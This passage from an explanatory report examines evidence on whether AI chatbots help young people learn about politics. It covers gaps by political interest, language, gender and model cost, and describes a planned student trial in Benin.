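The German researchers also argue that heavier use probably won't change this, because people who had used AI for longer didn't use it more for politics. This is weak evidence about the future, because the survey compared different people at one time and didn't track how anyone's habits changed. But the Reuters Institute's survey found the same divide in 2026.

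Social media shows people political content they didn't ask for, while chatbots mostly respond to questions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites evidence that engaging with political posts made adolescents more interested in politics. One drawback it describes is that some users stop looking for news because they expect to see it anyway. If teenagers spent less time on social media and more with chatbots, they might get better answers about politics but come across it less often.

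A better reply is that people come to politics through practical problems. Many of the recorded political conversations were about documents and public services, and Zu links them to older research in which citizens limit the effort they put into getting information and rely on tools that make it easier to understand things and act on them. CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India and found that the need to act was a major reason they used them.

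A 19-year-old who would never ask a chatbot about the parties' rent policies may well ask whether her landlord can raise her rent by 15%. She could learn from the answer what the law is and that Parliament is considering a new one. Surveys about "news" or "elections" would probably miss this kind of learning, as would most tests of political knowledge. But she could also learn how to challenge the increase without finding out which party wants to change the rules.

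### Answers in other languages and from cheaper models

Some of the people who stand to gain most from chatbots get worse answers. In the Stanford test, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered an average of 79% of the questions correctly in Hindi and 89% to 91% in each of the other five languages, so they were wrong about twice as often in Hindi.

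The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The problem was again in the search, where models answering in Hindi cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap may come from the questions, which differed by language. One Hindi question was about exactly when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the city of Kanpur, details few foreign outlets would report.

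The Institute for Strategic Dialogue avoided this problem in its audit by asking the same American voting questions in English and Spanish. The Spanish answers were still worse. Chatbots' fluency in many languages is an advantage, but it doesn't give speakers of those languages equally good information.

Chatbots can lack local political news, even in wealthy countries. When researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot in Swedish about an election, it relied heavily on English-language sources and cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, according to Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News*. The researchers attributed this to Swedish publishers blocking AI companies from collecting their pages. Publishers have good commercial reasons to do so, but a young Swede who asks a chatbot may get a foreign account of Swedish politics as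 a result. In Senegal, none of the chatbots tested by AfricTivistes, a network of African online activists, and Democracy Reporting International could take account of recent political developments.

The evidence on price is less consistent. In the BBC test, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 85% of questions correctly, while the older, smaller GPT-4o mini answered 69%. A student whose free account relies on a small model could get many more wrong answers. This fits the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's finding about cheaper models. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about two percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which is more expensive to run. Flash had generated the questions, which may have helped it.

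Web search seems to matter more for accuracy than the size of the model. Models that had answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly got only 51% to 61% right with search turned off. If a company limits how often free users' questions trigger a search, those users could lose far more accuracy than they would from using a smaller model. To measure what a paid subscription adds, researchers would need to ask the free and paid versions of one chatbot the same political questions on the same day.

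### When every user gains and the gap still grows

A tool can help everyone who uses it and still widen the gap between the more and less informed. Suppose a school has 100 pupils who follow politics and 100 who don't. On a knowledge test, those who follow politics average 70 points and the others average 40. Using a chatbot adds ten points to a pupil's score. Sixty of the pupils who follow politics use it, but only 20 of the others do.

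The average rises to 76 among the more interested pupils and 42 among the less interested. Eighty pupils know more and none know less, but the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 34. To keep it at 30, the 20 less interested users would each have had to gain 30 points, three times as much as the more interested users gained. If a teacher had got all 200 pupils to use the chatbot in class, the averages would have been 80 and 50, and the gap would have stayed at 30.

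Real differences in use are nearly as large as in this example. In the Reuters Institute's figures, people extremely interested in news were 2.7 times as likely to use chatbots for it as those who were not very interested. Each less interested user would need to learn 2.7 times as much as each highly interested user to keep the knowledge gap from widening. In the German test of Gemini's voting advice, the people least interested in politics gained the most, but only by 43%, and the gain was in how closely a party matched their views, not in knowledge. A similar advantage in knowledge would be much too small to keep the gap from widening.

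Most experiments on learning can't show whether chatbots narrow or widen the gap in political knowledge, because the researchers decided who would use the chatbot. The experiments measure how much users learn, but the gap also depends on who chooses to use one.

Researchers made a similar prediction about newspapers and television before chatbots existed. The *knowledge gap hypothesis* holds that when the mass media put more information into a society, the gap between the better and worse informed widens. But the gap doesn't always widen, and *Learning about climate politics during COP 21*, a study of public knowledge around the 2015 Paris climate summit, set out to explain one that had shrunk. A limit on what there is to learn can stop a gap from growing. If the evening news repeats the same five facts, viewers who already know them learn nothing while others catch up. The limit is much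 higher with chatbots, because a well-informed user can keep asking harder questions.

A wider gap doesn't justify taking the tool away from the 80 pupils who learnt something. But the gap could still harm the others if politicians pay more attention to voters who know what they have promised.

### The gap between women and men

Most studies find that men score higher than women on tests of political knowledge. *Cross-National Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge* groups the proposed explanations into the content and format of the test questions, women's roles and resources in society, and political institutions such as electoral systems. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the tests are written.

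In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala report an experiment with about 920 people in the United States and India. Participants took a test about a party's policies before and after getting news on the subject. Some got the news from a chatbot and others from a plain list. The articles came either from Google News or from a system built around GPT-4o that imitated ChatGPT's news search.

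Despite the paper's title, its detailed results show that women gained more knowledge from the chatbots than men did. The table compares everyone with women who got the Google News list, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| How people got the news | Women's gain | Men's gain | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, list | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, list | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o, chatbot | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
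| Google News, chatbot | 0.75 | 0.34 | −0.41 |

With the Google News list, men gained slightly more than women, though the difference could be due to chance. With either chatbot, women gained at least as much as men. The change in men's lead was clearly significant for the Google News chatbot but not for the GPT-4o one.

The gap that widened may have been in people's ability to recognise misinformation. *The News with ChatGPT*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, concludes that women and non-binary participants learnt more than men but became worse at telling true claims from false ones. The later version doesn't settle this, because it labels the same measure both "discernment", where a high score is good, and "susceptibility", where a high score is bad. Depending on which label is right, the chatbots made men either worse or better at recognising falsehoods, and hardly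 affected women in either case.

The participants were also very unlike most people who lack political information. About 95% of those in India had a master's degree or a doctorate, and only about one in ten of all participants was under 25. The study's design and numbers closely match an experiment in which Jaidka and other colleagues found that chatbot users overrated what they had learnt, so the two papers probably describe the same people. The conversations that Furniturewala and colleagues analysed may also come from this group.

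Chatbots seem less likely to widen the gap between women and men than the gap between people with more and less interest in politics. In February 2026, the same share of American men and women (44%) used ChatGPT, according to the Pew Research Center, although men were more likely to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. In Britain, men were slightly more likely than women to get political information from chatbots. Women who used them would need to gain only about a quarter more on average than men who did to make up for that difference. In Jaidka and Furniturewala's experiment, the benefit of a chatbot over the Google News list was at least twice as large for women as for men.

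### A trial with students in Benin

Most of this evidence comes from places where people can already look things up easily. In Benin, only 32% of people have internet access, and mobile data is expensive. People who go online only by phone often rely on one or two apps, and comparing websites on a small screen is hard. A chatbot inside an app they already use could save them more effort than it would save a student in London.

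In *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, Eke and colleagues (2026) planned a trial of chatbot access with about 3,000 students from two public universities around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. They assigned a third of the students to a general chatbot on WhatsApp, a third to the same chatbot plus a fact-checking one called AskVera, and a third to neither. The chatbots were due to be available from 2 April to 15 May at the researchers' expense. The main outcomes include political knowledge, turnout, choice of candidate and trust in institutions.

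Eke and colleagues have not published any results, and the trial runs until June 2027. Its design suits the question of access well because students choose how much to use the chatbots, and the researchers record that use. They could therefore compare how much students learnt and check whether those who knew least at the start ever asked about the election. They balanced the groups by gender, region and field of study, which should help them compare women with men.

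The students are paid to take quizzes that encourage them to use the chatbots, so the trial will probably overstate how often they would ask about politics unprompted. The trial also removes the cost of data, which is one of the main barriers in Benin. University students are among the better informed young people in the country, so even a large gain for them would not show what a chatbot could do for someone of the same age who left school at 14.
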